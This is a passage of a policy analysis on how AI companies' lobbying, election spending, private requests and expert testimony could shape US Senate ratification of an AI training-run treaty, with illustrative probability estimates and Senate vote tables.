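*The Closing Window* expects AI companies to lobby against restraint because their leaders believe in AI's benefits and stand to gain personally from continued development. It adds that the companies may use their own systems to sway public opinion. Amodei and Altman have since called for slower progress, which counts against the simplest version of this forecast. But neither has had to choose between a specific treaty and a new model. Both men's companies released models after the two called for a slower pace in September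 and before they appeared at the Security Council, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

Opponents could also quote the companies' earlier arguments. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how AI companies presented progress in AI as vital to national security, often citing competition with China. A senator who accepted that argument might see a treaty as surrender.

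Election spending is a less reliable tool for AI developers than the sums involved suggest. Super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited money on elections, spent $250 million from the AI and cryptocurrency industries on the 2026 campaign. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that, in the races this money could have changed, most of it backed losing candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans AI groups supported lost. But Republicans did badly nearly everywhere that year, so these defeats do not prove that AI money hurt them.

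The threat may still work on a senator worried about a primary. Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law, lost a congressional primary in June after both sides of the industry spent money on the race. Fortune (2026) found no earlier contest in which the two sides had opposed each other. His defeat may discourage legislators from leading on the issue, whether or not the money caused it.

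Political spending can also weaken the spender's endorsement. In February 1997 the Center for Security Policy, which opposed the chemical treaty, suggested that the CMA was compromising Lott by holding a fund-raiser for him. Krepon and colleagues say that another organization held the event and that only one CMA lobbyist attended. AI companies and their executives have given tens of millions of dollars, so opponents could make the same accusation with much better evidence.

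### Substitutes, private resistance and rival experts

A developer unwilling to oppose a treaty openly could support a weaker alternative. In 1997, according to the Congressional Record, a senator who doubted the Chemical Weapons Convention cited the Republican leaders' domestic bill as proof of "our commitment to do more".

The White House accord on AI safety or a new testing law could serve the same purpose. So could a bill to create an emergency shut-off for AI. Louisiana Republican John Kennedy sought unanimous consent to advance one in September 2026 but did not get it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). These measures might be useful, but none would bind a Chinese company. A developer that praised one of them while staying silent on the treaty would give senators a respectable reason to settle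 for that measure instead.

Private resistance is harder to detect than public opposition. A company might endorse a treaty in public, then ask negotiators for changes that could weaken it, such as a higher limit on training runs, an exemption for internal research and long notice of inspections. Drug companies' demands for control over access similarly weakened the inspections in the biological weapons protocol, and officials then rejected those inspections as too weak.

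Companies can request changes without trying to sabotage a treaty. The CMA helped write the chemical treaty's rules, and Altman has said that OpenAI helped word the employees' *Pacing the Frontier* statement. Senators could more easily tell constructive requests from sabotage if companies published the changes they had asked for. Senators could also ask each company whether it would still support the treaty without those changes.

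A public disagreement among AI developers might harm a treaty more than any company's private requests. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty after experts of equal rank disagreed about the reliability of old warheads. If Anthropic's engineers testified that inspectors could protect a model's parameters and Nvidia's or Meta's testified that they could not, few senators could tell who was right. Most would probably follow their party or wait, even if one side were less well informed, as long as both were well known.

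### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics say the leading laboratories want rules that would protect them from competitors. A treaty on training runs could have that effect if it limited computing power to less than was used to train the best existing models but let companies go on selling those models. Newcomers could not then legally train an equal model by the same methods.

Bayes' rule gives a rough measure of how much this should reduce a senator's trust. Say that a senator sees a 40 percent chance that the treaty is good for the country. A leading laboratory that might gain from the rules endorses 70 percent of good treaties and 50 percent of bad ones. A chip seller that would lose sales endorses only 20 percent of good treaties and 2 percent of bad ones. (The rates are again illustrative.)

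Leading laboratory: (0.40 × 0.70) / (0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.50) ≈ 0.48

Chip seller: (0.40 × 0.20) / (0.40 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.02) ≈ 0.87

| Company | Senator's estimate after an endorsement | Senator's estimate after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | 48% | 29% |
| Chip seller that would lose sales | 87% | 35% |

The chip seller's endorsement would be much stronger evidence than the laboratory's, but on these numbers the chip seller would endorse only about one treaty in eleven. More likely, the laboratory would endorse the treaty and the chip seller would not. If they judged independently, the senator's estimate would then be 43 percent, almost unchanged.

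A president might try to win over the chip seller with looser export controls. If that led the company to endorse 60 percent of good treaties and 50 percent of bad ones, its endorsement would raise the senator's confidence that a treaty was good to only 44 percent. The endorsement could still provide political cover if voters did not hear about the bargain.

The laboratories reply that they train the largest models and would therefore face the tightest limits. The plans by Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis apply only to the small class of models powerful enough to create catastrophic or strategic risks, Axios reports, so most start-ups would fall outside them. Altman told the Security Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", and said that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again.

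The argument about costs is the best of these. A laboratory has less reason to endorse a bad treaty if the treaty would stop its next model. If it endorsed 60 percent of good treaties and 20 percent of bad ones, its support would raise the senator's estimate that a treaty is good to 67 percent instead of 48.

How seriously to take the charge of self-interest depends on the treaty's terms. A senator would learn more from whether the treaty exempts existing models, and who sets the limit, than from anything an executive says about motives. Altman's appeal to democratic control is reassuring only if he would accept a limit he had not helped write. The laboratories' engineers can be right about inspections even if their employers hope to profit from the treaty.

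### Counting the votes

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and Republicans 44 from January 2027, according to Newsday's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). If every senator voted, a treaty limiting training runs would need 67 votes, so neither party could approve it alone.

That Senate will sit until January 2029, the month Donald Trump's term ends. Unless he leaves office early, only he can send it a treaty. He told the United Nations in September 2026 that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, so he would first have to change his mind. The table also gives figures for a later Democratic president with the same Senate, though the 2028 elections will almost certainly alter them.

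| President and support in the president's party | Votes from that party | Votes needed from the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, with every Republican | 44 | 23 of 56 Democrats (41%) |
| Trump, with 11 Republicans opposed | 33 | 34 of 56 Democrats (61%) |
| A Democrat, with every Democrat | 56 | 11 of 44 Republicans (25%) |
| A Democrat, with four Democrats opposed | 52 | 15 of 44 Republicans (34%) |

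Trump could probably win the votes more easily than a Democrat, as earlier Republican presidents often did with arms control treaties. But Democrats would control the committee and the schedule, and they could attach conditions without any Republican votes. They might demand stricter audits or penalties for companies. Enthusiastic support from the leading AI developers could then make some Democrats suspect that the treaty was a favor to big business. Trials run by a government laboratory would be more useful to Democrats than executives' praise.

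For a Democratic president, the outcome would depend on Republicans. Applying the shares of Republicans who supported earlier treaties to a party of 44 gives a rough idea of the range:

| Earlier vote | Share of Republicans in favor | Equivalent among 44 Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 53% | 23 |
| New START, 2010 | 33% | 15 |
| Disabilities convention, 2012 | 17% | 8 |
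| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1999 | 7% | 3 |

If every Democrat voted yes, the treaty would need 11 Republican votes. It would get 15 if the same share of Republicans supported it as supported New START. If four Democrats from states with large AI investments voted no, the president would need all 15.

Whether the industry is united or split could matter a great deal at that point. Suppose six Republicans were certain to vote yes, 20 were certain to vote no and 18 were undecided. The president would need nine of the 18. If each had a 40 percent chance of voting yes and they decided independently, the treaty would have a 26 percent chance of passing. If credible testimony from both laboratories and chip companies raised each senator's chance to 60 percent, the treaty's chance would rise to 87 percent.

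Real senators take cues from one another and their leaders, so they would be more likely to vote as a group. Testimony would therefore change the odds less than this calculation suggests. A developer could tell the undecided Republicans what an inspector would see in a data center in Virginia, but they would also need intelligence officials and military commanders to tell them whether China was hiding data centers.
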